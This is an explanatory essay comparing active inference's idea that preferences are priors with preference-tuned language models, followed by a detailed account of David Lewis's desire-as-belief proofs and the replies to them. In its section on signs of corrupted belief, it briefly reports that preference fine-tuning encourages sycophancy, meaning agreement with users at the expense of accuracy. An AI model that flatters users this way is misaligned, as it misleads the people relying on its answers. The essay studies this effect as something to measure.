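# Can one probability distribution hold both beliefs and preferences? Active inference and preference-tuned language models

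## Beliefs, preferences and the idea of storing both in one distribution

Most theories of rational choice represent an agent's beliefs and preferences separately. Beliefs are probabilities, such as how likely the bus is to come on time, and preferences are utilities or rewards, such as how much better it is if the bus does. Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed since the late 2000s, uses probabilities for both. In this theory, an agent's preferences are prior expectations about what it will observe, and the agent acts to make them come true.

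Developers of chat assistants do something close to this for engineering reasons. They first train a language model to predict text, then shift its probabilities toward answers that people favour. The probabilities originally reflected what a writer would be likely to put next, but after this shift they also reflect what a reader would like to see. It is unclear whether one distribution can do both jobs well.

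### A distribution as a model of the world

A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes. For example, a commuter might assign 0.75 to the bus coming on time and 0.25 to its coming late. These two numbers are a small model of the bus service, and how often the bus is on time can support or contradict them. They are also the commuter's prior, the probabilities held before some piece of evidence arrives.

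Conditioning turns a prior into a posterior, the probabilities held after seeing the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines the probability of S given T as the probability of both together divided by the probability of T. Suppose the board at the stop shows a delay notice on 60% of late days and, by mistake, on 10% of punctual days. A late day with a notice has probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and a punctual day with a notice has probability 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, so notices appear with probability 0.225. A commuter who sees one should give lateness a probability of 0.15 / 0.225, or two thirds, however much they would like the bus to be on time. The handbook chapter *Conditionalization* explains the rule by the idea that learning should reflect past suppositions, so a commuter who sees a notice should believe what they had supposed about days with one.

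Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A late bus has a surprise of 2 bits for someone who gave it a probability of 0.25, and about 0.58 bits for someone who has seen the notice and gives it two thirds. Active inference uses the same quantity. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns a model of its surroundings by reducing an upper bound on the surprise of its observations.

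Cross-entropy is average surprise when events follow one distribution and the probabilities come from another. If the bus is in fact punctual on only half of all days, the commuter without a notice to go by suffers 0.42 bits of surprise on the good days and 2 bits on the bad ones, an average of 1.21. Someone who gave each outcome 0.5 would average exactly 1 bit, and no other pair of numbers does better. The excess of 0.21 bits is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how badly one distribution stands in for another:

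D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p is the true distribution and q is the commuter's. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Swapping p and q in this example gives 0.19 bits instead of 0.21, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. The 0.21 bits also measure how much predictive accuracy the commuter loses per day by being optimistic.

### How a language model gets its distribution

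A language model gives a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. In an example from *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the text "The study found that" assigns 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. During training, the text already contains the next token. If it is "participants", the surprise is 3.6 bits, and if it is "students", 5.1 bits. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the surprise, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Because the average surprise is a cross-entropy, reducing it pulls the model's distribution toward that of the training text.

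The result is a base model. Because it was trained only to predict text, it is natural to read its probabilities as beliefs about text. A good base model should give "flat" a high probability after "the Earth is" on a flat-earth forum and a low one in a geology textbook, but neither probability is its estimate of how likely the Earth is to be flat. Researchers who want its beliefs about the world have to infer them indirectly, for instance from the probabilities it gives to the answer letters in a multiple-choice exam.

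Base models also make poor assistants, because they treat an instruction as text to continue. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and the methods described next.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the training objective but changes the text. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. According to Barolo, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations written by human annotators. Later systems often use millions of examples, some of them synthetic. The model is still trained to predict text, but from a narrower and better-behaved population of writers than the web as a whole.

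Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the objective. Annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any response by how much people would like it. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Too much of this training can ruin the model's command of language, so developers commonly keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two models. A response gains probability at this stage because it scored well, whether or not a person was likely to write it.

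Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, one that an annotator chose and one they rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model's probabilities as the baseline. If the reference model gives a frank reply a probability of 0.02 and a kind reply 0.01, and annotators prefer the kind one, training raises the ratio of kind to frank from one half to perhaps two. The loss depends only on how that ratio changes, so both probabilities can fall as long as the frank reply's falls proportionally further. Preference fine-tuning is the general term for RLHF, DPO and related methods. A later section derives the formula that connects them to Bayesian updating.

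### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims given a 70% probability turn out true 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions, and compare two ways of attaching confidence to the same ten answers.

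| | Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 5 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Careful | 60% | 5 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 10 | 7 | 0.20 |

The careful version has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.00 = 0.05, and the overconfident version has an ECE of 0.20. Both get seven answers out of ten right, so a model's calibration can worsen without any loss of accuracy.

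ECE has two weaknesses. First, it is noisy in small samples. With five predictions at 90%, the closest possible accuracies are 80% and 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show a gap of at least 0.10. Second, a forecaster can have a low ECE while knowing very little. Someone who assigns 70% to every claim in a set where 70% are true has an ECE of zero without ever telling a true claim from a false one.

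### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually separate belief from desire by what should change when the mind and the world disagree. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire should, roughly, get the world changed to match it. The standard illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's, from 1957. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes it before criticising the idea. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list and the shopping disagree, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective's record and the shopping disagree, the mistake is in the record. The two sheets could carry exactly the same words, so the words alone don't settle which sheet is the list. Likewise, the numbers in a table of probabilities don't settle whether it holds beliefs or preferences.

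Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that beliefs and desires differ in how they react to contrary evidence. On his account, a belief that p tends to disappear when its owner has a perception that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to survive and to dispose its owner to bring p about. Sobel and Copp find counterexamples on both sides. Fred sees black storm clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but his belief that it won't rain survives, as a desire would. Sue roots for a football team until it starts losing, so her desire disappears as a belief would. Sobel and Copp also argue that Smith's definition is circular, because a perception drives out a belief only if the person takes the perception to be accurate, which is itself a belief.

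The circularity matters less in a formal model, because the modeller decides what counts as an observation. The example of Fred is a more serious problem. If the commuter's prior for a punctual bus is 0.999 instead of 0.75, the delay notice only lowers it to 0.994, and from outside, such a belief is hard to distinguish from a goal. Still, Sobel and Copp argue against using direction of fit to define belief and desire, and they accept that different norms apply to the two. For present purposes, it is enough that resistance to good evidence is a fault in a belief but need not be one in a desire.

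In some systems, an adjustable parameter sets the direction of fit. *Direction of fit*, an Alignment Forum essay, describes a handshaking robot with a prior about how handshakes go and a parameter for how much that prior adjusts to the other person's movements. At a low setting the robot grips firmly and forcefully, and at a high setting it goes along with whatever the other person does. The essay then applies the idea to language models. A base model mirrors the text it is given, so its fit is mostly mind-to-world. A chat model steers toward a certain style and away from certain subjects, which looks more like world-to-mind fit.

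### A strong claim and a weak one

"Preferences are priors" can mean two quite different things.

The strong form of the claim is that preferences are just priors, so a mind needs only one kind of state. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark wrote in their 2020 letter *Controlled Optimism* that on their account "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Predictions vary in precision, which is the confidence attached to them relative to incoming evidence. An agent acts to fulfil a prediction when its precision is high and revises it when its precision is low. Their example is a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, discovers that she is not that good at it, and lowers her expectations, so that what had worked as a goal becomes a belief.

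Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a single state cannot represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it to be holding a mug. Precision makes this worse, in their view, because giving more weight to the prediction leaves less for the evidence that could correct it. People watch and correct their movements while reaching, which suggests that the brain keeps beliefs and desires separate at least at some level.

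The weak form, that preferences can be written in the notation of priors, is hard to dispute. *Active inference* (2019), a survey comparing active inference with reinforcement learning, points out that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a prior preference, or the other way round. If a punctual bus has a reward of 2 and a late one a reward of 0, exponentiating with base e and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 gives 0.88 for punctual and 0.12 for late. The theory calls such a distribution a preference prior. But the commuter who has read the delay notice still believes the bus will be punctual with a probability of only one third. Under the weak form, the agent keeps these two numbers for a punctual bus in separate distributions, while under the strong form it has only one distribution for both.

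Much of the recent literature defends only the weak form. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) argues that the formalism contains terms readily identifiable as desires. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) assigns beliefs to the agent's posterior over hidden states and desires to its prior preferences over observations, and presents this as keeping the classical division intact. Friston co-authored both that paper and the 2020 letter. The strong form persists in *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025), which calls the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary.

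Language models fall between the weak and strong forms. During RLHF, the reference model and the reward model are separate networks, as in the weak form. The developer then releases a single network with a single next-token distribution, which looks much more like the strong form, even if nobody involved holds the theory.

### Three signs of a corrupted belief

Storing preferences in the same distribution as beliefs does not by itself harm the beliefs. Any harm should show up in measurements, and there are three to check.

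One sign that preferences have altered a model's beliefs is lost calibration, measured as a rise in expected calibration error (ECE) between a base model and its post-trained version on the same questions. Another is excess probability for whatever the training favoured, such as flattering judgements, agreeable answers or good outcomes. Barolo notes that preference fine-tuning encourages sycophancy, which is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy would be an example of this bias if it changes the model's probability estimates as well as its replies. ECE can miss the bias completely. If a model gives each of ten claims a 70% probability and seven are true, the pooled error is zero. But if only two of the five welcome claims are true, while all five unwelcome ones are, the model overrates the welcome claims by 30 points and underrates the unwelcome ones by 30.

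The last sign is worse prediction of text and people, measured by higher cross-entropy on ordinary human writing or poorer forecasts of what people will choose. This bears on a puzzle in *Direction of fit*, which observes that when a chat model refuses to discuss suicide, one can call this a desire to avoid the subject or a strong prior that the assistant character never discusses it, and that the two descriptions are equivalent. They may well be equivalent for the assistant's own lines, but they differ when the model has to predict somebody else. A prior about one character should not change the forecasts for novelists, angry customers and experimental subjects, whereas a preference that has spread to the model's general expectations would make it predict that all of these people sound more like the assistant.

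None of the three proves by itself that preferences caused the damage. Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's range of text before any preference data are used, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may alter confidence for reasons unrelated to preferences. The most informative comparisons follow one model through its stages of training to show the change at each stage separately.

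## David Lewis's proof that desire is not a kind of belief, 1988 and 1996

Philosophers were debating whether a belief can function as a desire well before active inference existed. One version of the idea is that a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. David Lewis, an American philosopher, published a mathematical argument against this version in 1988 and a shorter one in 1996. He argued that nobody could follow this rule while also learning from evidence in the standard Bayesian way, except in some trivial cases.

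### Humeans and anti-Humeans

David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that reason is the slave of the passions. Lewis's *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999) interprets this to mean that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs. On the Humean view, people use their beliefs to work out how to get what they want, but no belief by itself makes anyone want anything. Hájek and Pettit's *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) explains that Humeans apply this even to perfectly rational agents.

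Anti-Humeans think that some beliefs about the good motivate people by themselves. Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) opens with an example that favours their view. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. A member of the department reluctantly votes for Meane because they believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered, so a belief seems to have overridden their desire to hire Neiss.

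Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold. The voter feels enthusiasm for having Neiss as a colleague and none for hiring the best philosopher available, but nobody said that only warm desires can move people. Once cold desires count as desires, the anti-Humean has to make a bolder claim, that the voter's cold desire is itself a belief about what is good, or at least that a rational person can't have one without the other. Lewis treats these two versions as equivalent. If the claim were right, we could explain behaviour by referring only to beliefs.

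### Desirability and the averaging rule

To test the claim, Lewis needed a theory in which both beliefs and desires have numbers, and he used the one that Richard Jeffrey published in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965. Jeffrey's desirability is the expected value of a proposition given that it is true:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) u(w)

Here w runs over possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, and u(w) is how good the agent finds world w. The weights are the agent's probabilities for the worlds, given that A is true. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey that V(A) measures news value, or how welcome it would be to learn that A is true.

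An averaging rule follows from the definition. If A and B can't both be true, then, as Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, writes it,

V(A or B) = V(A) P(A | A or B) + V(B) P(B | A or B)

Suppose the department might also leave the post empty, and the voter gives a desirability of 0.9 to Neiss getting the job and 0.5 to Meane getting it. If the two are equally likely, the news that the department has hired somebody has a desirability of 0.7. If a rumour then makes Meane three times as likely as Neiss, the same news has a desirability of only 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6, even though the voter's opinion of the candidates hasn't changed.

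So beliefs already affect desires in Jeffrey's theory. A Humean has no reason to object, because the probabilities don't determine the values u(w).

Lewis favoured causal decision theory, a rival to Jeffrey's, for deciding how to act. Hájek and Pettit explain that he still thought Jeffrey's theory adequate for measuring how much someone wants something to be true, whether or not they can bring it about.

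### The desire-as-belief thesis

The phrase "to the extent that they believe it to be good" is ambiguous, because both belief and goodness can come in degrees. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, separates the possible readings. On one reading, only goodness has degrees, so wanting something to degree x means being certain that its goodness is x. Someone who thinks its goodness is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 should want it to degree 0.5. But on this reading they would then have to be certain that its goodness is 0.5, a value they have ruled out.

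Lewis's official version makes goodness all or nothing and gives degrees to belief. A voter who is 80% confident that hiring Meane would be good therefore wants Meane hired to degree 0.8. In symbols, the desire-as-belief thesis is

V(A) = P(A°)

where A° (pronounced "A halo") is the proposition that A is good. One could also let both belief and goodness vary, and equate desire with expected goodness. According to both Collins and Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Lewis's argument extends to that version, so the simple one loses no generality.

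The equation requires desirabilities to lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do. They can be rescaled to fit whenever they have an upper and a lower limit. The proposition A° must also stay the same when the agent's beliefs change. If the anti-Humean could pick a new A° for every state of mind, some proposition would nearly always have the right probability, and Lewis thought a victory on those terms would be too easy to mean much.

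Most importantly, the equation has to hold through every rational change of belief, because the thesis asserts a necessary connection between belief and desire, and a connection that new information could break would not be necessary. Williams points out that the result would also trouble someone who only hoped that what they want would match what they think good, since the least bit of information could end that match.

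### The 1996 proof

Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and suppose that the voter's present state of mind satisfies the thesis:

(1) V(A) = P(A°)

The voter now learns that A is true and nothing else, and conditions on it. The thesis must still hold, so the new desirability of A, written V_A(A), equals the new probability of A°, which is its old probability given A:

(2) V_A(A) = P(A° | A)

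The next premise is Invariance, which says that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged:

(3) V_A(A) = V(A)

Williams shows how this follows from the formula for desirability. The weights in V(A) are already probabilities given A, the proposition that Meane has the job. Conditioning on A again doesn't change them, so V(A) stays the same as long as the values of the individual worlds do.

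Lewis had argued in 1988 that those values don't depend on the agent's opinions about what is good, because a fully specific world already includes the facts about what is good in it. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, quote his example. Lewis says it would be good if pain were the only good thing and everybody were about to suffer excruciating, everlasting pain. He thinks that pain is not good, so he gives this case a negligible probability, but its value stays high. Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, as does Stefánsson (2014) in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*. Other critics dispute other premises.

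Putting the three lines together gives

(4) P(A° | A) = P(A°)

In other words, A and A° are independent. This is an odd requirement, because if the voter trusts the department's judgement, the news that it chose Meane is some evidence that choosing Meane was good. But an agent could satisfy (4) by chance, so Lewis still had to show that (4) can't continue to hold as the agent learns more.

Suppose that A and A° are independent and each have a probability of 0.5, so each of the four combinations in the table below has a probability of a quarter. A colleague who knows the result reveals only that either Meane got the job or it would have been good if Meane had. Conditioning on this rules out the combination in which both are false and raises the probability of each of the other three to a third.

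| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| Meane hired, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane hired, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane not hired, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane not hired, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(A° given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| V(A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The probability of A° has risen to 2/3, but its probability given A is still 1/2, so line (4) is now false. The last row shows the failure more directly, because the desirability of hiring Meane is still 1/2. The colleague's remark didn't rule out any world in which Meane is hired or change the relative probabilities of those worlds. The voter is now more confident that hiring Meane would be good but doesn't want it any more than before.

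P(A°) and V(A) diverge because P(A°) counts every world in which hiring Meane would be good, including those in which it doesn't happen, while V(A) averages only over the worlds in which Meane is hired.

If the colleague had instead revealed that either Meane got the job or it would not have been good, P(A°) would have dropped to 1/3, while V(A) stayed at 1/2. The belief would then have been 2/3 of the desire, whereas with the colleague's actual evidence it was 4/3 of it. Hájek and Pettit therefore also reject weaker theses on which desire is only roughly equal to the belief, or proportional to it.

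One could give up Bayesian updating instead of the thesis. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, thinks the proof is unsound for other reasons, but agrees with Lewis that if one of the two has to go, it should be the thesis.

### Which cases survive

The proof doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Conditioning on "A or A°" always divides P(A°) by the probability of the disjunction. This raises P(A°) whenever it was above zero and the disjunction was less than certain, but leaves P(A° | A) unchanged. If A and A° are independent and the agent is certain about neither, all four combinations of their truth and falsity have positive probability, so the proof works.

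The thesis therefore holds only if, for every A, the agent is certain either about A or about A°. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995) states this result in its title. An opinionated agent has no uncertainty about the facts, so it has nothing to learn.

The reason the alternative is indifference is less obvious. Suppose the voter is unsure whether the job will go to Neiss, to Meane or to nobody. The thesis now requires the voter to be certain, of anything they are unsure about, either that it is good or that it isn't, so its desirability must be 1 or 0. If Neiss had 1 and Meane 0, the averaging rule would give "Neiss or Meane gets the job" a desirability strictly between the two. That isn't allowed, because the post may stay empty and so the voter is unsure about that proposition too. Neiss and Meane must therefore have the same desirability,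 and by the same reasoning so must every other pair of outcomes, which means the voter doesn't care who gets the job or whether anyone does.

An anti-Humean might reply that one of the four combinations is impossible, though Williams thinks that if the thesis needs this kind of help, "the game is already up". For example, if nothing could count as good unless it happened, A° would imply A. Independence would then hold only for an agent who was certain that Meane had the job or certain that hiring Meane wasn't good.

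### How the 1988 argument differed

In the 1996 proof, the voter becomes certain of what they learn. The 1988 argument used Jeffrey conditioning, a more general rule that also covers evidence that shifts probabilities without producing certainty. If a rumour changes the probability of some proposition E to x, the new probability of any other proposition is x times its old probability given E, plus (1 − x) times its old probability given not-E. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, say the proof assumes that this kind of updating is rationally permissible.

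Hájek and Pettit summarise the algebra. As the evidence shifts, the probability of A° changes as a linear function, while the desirability of A changes as a ratio of two linear functions. The two can't stay equal except in trivial cases.

To see this with numbers, let E be the proposition that the dean supports Meane. Meane gets the job with probability 0.8 if the dean is supportive and 0.2 if not. Hiring Meane has a desirability of 0.6 with the dean's support and 0.1 without it. When the voter gives E a probability of x, the desirability of hiring Meane is

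V(A) = (0.02 + 0.46x) / (0.2 + 0.6x)

The desirability is 0.1 when x is 0, 0.5 when x is one half and 0.6 when x is 1. If the thesis holds at both ends, P(A°) must also be 0.1 and 0.6 there. But P(A°) is linear in x, so it equals 0.1 + 0.5x, which is only 0.35 at the midpoint. The desirability is higher there because Meane is more likely to be hired with the dean's support than without it. Given that Meane is hired, the probability that the dean is supportive is 0.8, while P(A°) gives the two possibilities equal weight.

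The 1988 argument also relied on a form of Invariance, but only for fully specific possibilities. Lewis later called this proof "needlessly complicated". Arló Costa, Collins and Levi had published a simpler one in 1995, and Lewis's 1996 version is shorter still.

### Desire as conditional belief

The 1996 paper also discusses an alternative that the argument doesn't touch. Lewis split the thesis into two equations, the independence condition in line (4) and

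V(A) = P(A° | A)

The second equation sets the desire for A equal to the probability that A is good given that A is true. In the hiring example, both sides stay at 1/2 after the colleague's remark. The philosopher Huw Price pointed out in 1989 that Lewis's original argument doesn't refute this version.

Lewis answered that the conditional version amounts to a different doctrine, which he called Desire by Necessity. With goodness all or nothing, each fully specific world is either good or not, and has a value of 1 or 0. Let G be the proposition that the actual world is one of the good ones. By the averaging rule, the desirability of A is then the probability of G given A:

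V(A) = P(G | A)

Campbell notes that Lewis did not try to refute Desire by Necessity and even called it comparatively unproblematic. Lewis objected that it is "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". On Campbell's reconstruction, Lewis wanted to answer an anti-Humean who allows equally rational and equally well-informed people to want different things, whereas Desire by Necessity gives them all the same ultimate goal, G.

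## Replies to Lewis, and what his result means for preferences written as priors

Some of Lewis's critics revised the desire-as-belief thesis, others revised the decision theory around it, and a few denied that his proof is sound. Most of the replies keep some link between wanting a thing and believing it to be good. But none makes the desire for a thing equal to the probability that it will happen, as the strong claim that preferences are just priors would require.

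### Desire as expected goodness

The philosopher John Broome replied in 1991 that an anti-Humean needn't match a desire with any single belief. His proposal, as Bradley and Stefánsson present it, sorts possible worlds by how good they are. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the actual world is good to degree i, a rational agent desires A as much as they expect the world to be good, given A:

V(A) = Σ i P(Gᵢ | A)

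Suppose that if Meane gets the job, the world has a 60% chance of being good to degree 10 and a 40% chance of being good to degree 5. The desirability of Meane getting the job is then 8. The colleague's remark in Lewis's proof rules out only worlds in which Meane doesn't get the job, so the desirability stays at 8 and Broome's equation still holds.

The equation is safe partly because it is a weak claim. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it follows from Jeffrey's formula once the value of each world is its goodness. Broome himself thought Humeans could accept it too. They would say that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, which anti-Humeans would deny.

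Allowing many degrees of goodness also solves a problem unrelated to updating. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are, say, 95% certain that saving Ann would be good. You also find saving both twice as desirable as saving her alone, meaning that you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. If desire equalled the probability of being good, you would have to be 190% certain that saving both is good. With six friends in the water, you could be at most one-sixth certain that saving any one of them is good.

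Broome warned against replacing P(Gᵢ | A) with the probability of a fixed proposition, "A is good to degree i". Lewis had argued in 1976 that, outside trivial cases, no fixed proposition has a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. On Broome's account, then, a desire is a number calculated from many beliefs and a table of how good each world is, not the strength of any one belief.

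If goodness can only be 1 or 0, Broome's equation becomes Desire by Necessity, the version that Lewis did not try to refute. Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *A Triviality Result for the "Desire by Necessity" Thesis* (2015) argues that this version also holds only in trivial cases once further conditions are added. Without those conditions, the equation is consistent, since one can pick any set of good worlds and define V(A) as the probability of that set given A. So the result depends on them, and a defender of Broome can dispute them.

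### Causal decision theory and idealised agents

Byrne and Hájek argued in 1997 that an anti-Humean could escape by adopting causal decision theory. This theory evaluates A by what would happen if A were true, whereas Jeffrey's asks what is likely given the news that A is true. It replaces V(A) with

U(A) = Σ P(w would be actual if A were true) V(w)

In the hiring example, let good worlds have value 1 and other worlds 0, and let A° be the proposition that the world would be good if Meane got the job. Before the colleague's remark, U(A) and P(A°) are both 1/2. Afterwards they are both 2/3, because U(A) also counts the worlds in which Meane didn't get the job but which would have been good if Meane had. Lewis's counterexample therefore doesn't refute this version.

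U violates Invariance, the premise that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate this with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put £1,000 in one box, and £1 million in a second box only if she expected the player to take the second box alone. A player who thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there values taking both boxes at £501,000, because the choice can't change what is inside. Once the player learns that they will take both, the second box is almost certainly empty, and the value drops to about £1,000.

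Even with the causal reply, the simple thesis fails in the example of the drowning friends, because a causal decision theorist will also find saving both about twice as valuable as saving one. The causal reply therefore also needs more than two degrees of goodness.

Byrne and Hájek also suggested that Lewis's refutation may apply only to highly idealised agents. Real people don't have an exact probability for every proposition, and they rarely update by strictly conditioning on what they observe. The suggestion is less helpful to anyone designing a formal agent that does both.

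### Goodness that depends on the agent's state of mind

Hájek and Pettit drop Lewis's requirement that A° stay fixed and let A° depend on the agent's current probabilities and values. In the hiring example, the colleague's remark raises the probability of the old A° to 2/3 while V(A) stays at 1/2. If half of the worlds in which Meane did not get the job but would have been a good choice stop counting as A° worlds, the probability of the new A° is 1/2 and the equation holds again.

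Lewis thought such a victory too easy. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory", and add that it may not be so easy. A person probably has only finitely many degrees of belief, so some degrees of desire might have no matching degree of belief.

They also argue that respectable theories of ethics already make goodness or rightness shift in this way. G. E. Moore described a view, subjectivism, on which "this is good" means "I approve of this", so its content depends on the speaker. Some consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results given what the agent believes. So taking an umbrella can be right for someone who has heard a forecast of rain and not for someone who hasn't.

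A familiar objection to subjectivism is that it makes disagreement disappear. If I call an act good and you deny it, I am reporting that I approve of it and you are reporting that you don't, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who take themselves to be similarly minded will treat a difference in attitude as a sign that somebody has made a mistake, so they still have something to argue about. This seems adequate as a defence of moral conversation. But if "good" means "approved of by me", the belief that something is good is a belief about one's own desires, so it can hardly replace them.

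### Is Invariance true?

Jeffrey's theory can be read as rejecting Invariance. A tautology is a proposition that is true in every world, such as "the bus will be on time or it won't". Learning a tautology tells you nothing new, so Jeffrey gave it a constant desirability, by convention 0. The averaging rule then requires the desirabilities of a punctual bus and a late bus, weighted by their probabilities, to average to 0.

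Suppose a commuter gives a punctual bus a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 1, and a late bus a desirability of −3. If the probability of a punctual bus rises to 0.9 and the gap between the two desirabilities stays at 4, they become 0.4 and −3.6. Once the commuter is certain that the bus will be punctual, they are 0 and −4. Bradley and Stefánsson quote Jeffrey's conclusion that "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true". They find the same thought in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they don't have.

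Lewis's defence of Invariance relied on fully specific worlds that already determine what is good in them. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a world would also have to determine whether it is good that this world is actual, which requires propositions that evaluate themselves. Bradley and Christian List's framework avoids such propositions by pairing each purely factual world with a separate set of facts about goodness. One can state the desire-as-belief thesis in this framework without assuming Invariance.

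It is unclear how much depends on this dispute. In the bus example, each step lowers both desirabilities by the same amount, so the commuter's ranking never changes. Schwarz compares the disagreement to arguing over whether temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* lists Jeffrey himself among those who assume Invariance or something close to it, which also suggests the choice of scale is a convention.

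Choosing Jeffrey's scale does little to help Lewis's original thesis. The thesis needs desirabilities between 0 and 1, so the neutral value must be some k in that range. Learning A would bring the desirability of A to k, and the thesis would then require P(A° | A) to be k as well. This would hold for every A, so the agent would have to give an epidemic, if one happened, exactly the same probability of being good as a cure, if one were found.

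Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple thesis anyway, because of the drowning friends example. They defend a version of Broome's thesis, in which Gᵢ stands for whichever worlds currently have desirability i, a set that changes as the agent learns. Their solution is therefore close to Hájek and Pettit's. They add that an objectivist about ethics can accept it, because the ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed while their desirabilities change.

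### Campbell's objection

Campbell grants Invariance and looks for the mistake elsewhere. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good that something good obtains, so the thesis gives H a desirability of 1 and its negation 0. By the averaging rule, the desirability of a tautology is then P(H). After the agent learns A, the same reasoning gives A a desirability of P(H | A), and by Invariance that was its desirability all along. Putting this together with the thesis gives

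P(A°) = P(H | A)

If the thesis is true, the probability of A° is really a conditional probability, and A° is always independent of A. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question by treating A and A° as logically independent propositions.

The derivation works, but it arguably counts against the thesis more than against Lewis. If A° is an ordinary proposition, true in some worlds and false in others, the colleague's remark can raise its probability without changing P(H | A). Campbell has therefore derived from the thesis a condition that ordinary propositions can't generally meet. He anticipates this reply and answers that it would be a new argument resting on Lewis's disputed work on conditionals. His answer may be enough to show that Lewis's own proof was flawed, but it doesn't show that a fixed proposition could play the role of A°.

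### When the preference is the probability

The strong claim about priors differs from all of these theses. Lewis's opponent equates wanting A with believing a second proposition, that A is good. If a preference is simply a prior, there is no second proposition. The strength of the preference for A is then the probability of A, or some quantity that rises with it, such as its logarithm. Lewis's theorem doesn't apply directly to this claim.

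Two features of Jeffrey's theory count against it more directly, however the dispute over Invariance is settled. The papers describing these features are not about active inference, so this application goes beyond their claims.

One concerns what happens when an agent learns something. If preference were probability, the delay notice that raised the commuter's probability of a late bus to two thirds would also have made them want a late bus twice as much as a punctual one. If they became certain that the bus was late, they would want lateness most of all. Nobody in this debate thinks learning has that effect. Lewis holds that learning that A is true leaves the desire for A unchanged, while Bradley and Stefánsson hold that it moves the desire to neutral.

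A defender could hold the preference prior fixed when the delay notice arrives, but beliefs would then need a separate distribution, which is the weak form of the claim.

The other feature is averaging, which *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) lists among the axioms of Jeffrey's theory. It means that getting one or other of two incompatible outcomes never ranks above getting the better one. Probabilities add, so if two incompatible outcomes each have a probability of 0.25, the probability of getting one or the other is 0.5. If preference were probability, an agent would therefore prefer getting one or the other to getting either one in particular. For example, it would prefer "I win £100 or break a leg" to "I win £100". It would most prefer the tautology, which has a probability of 1.

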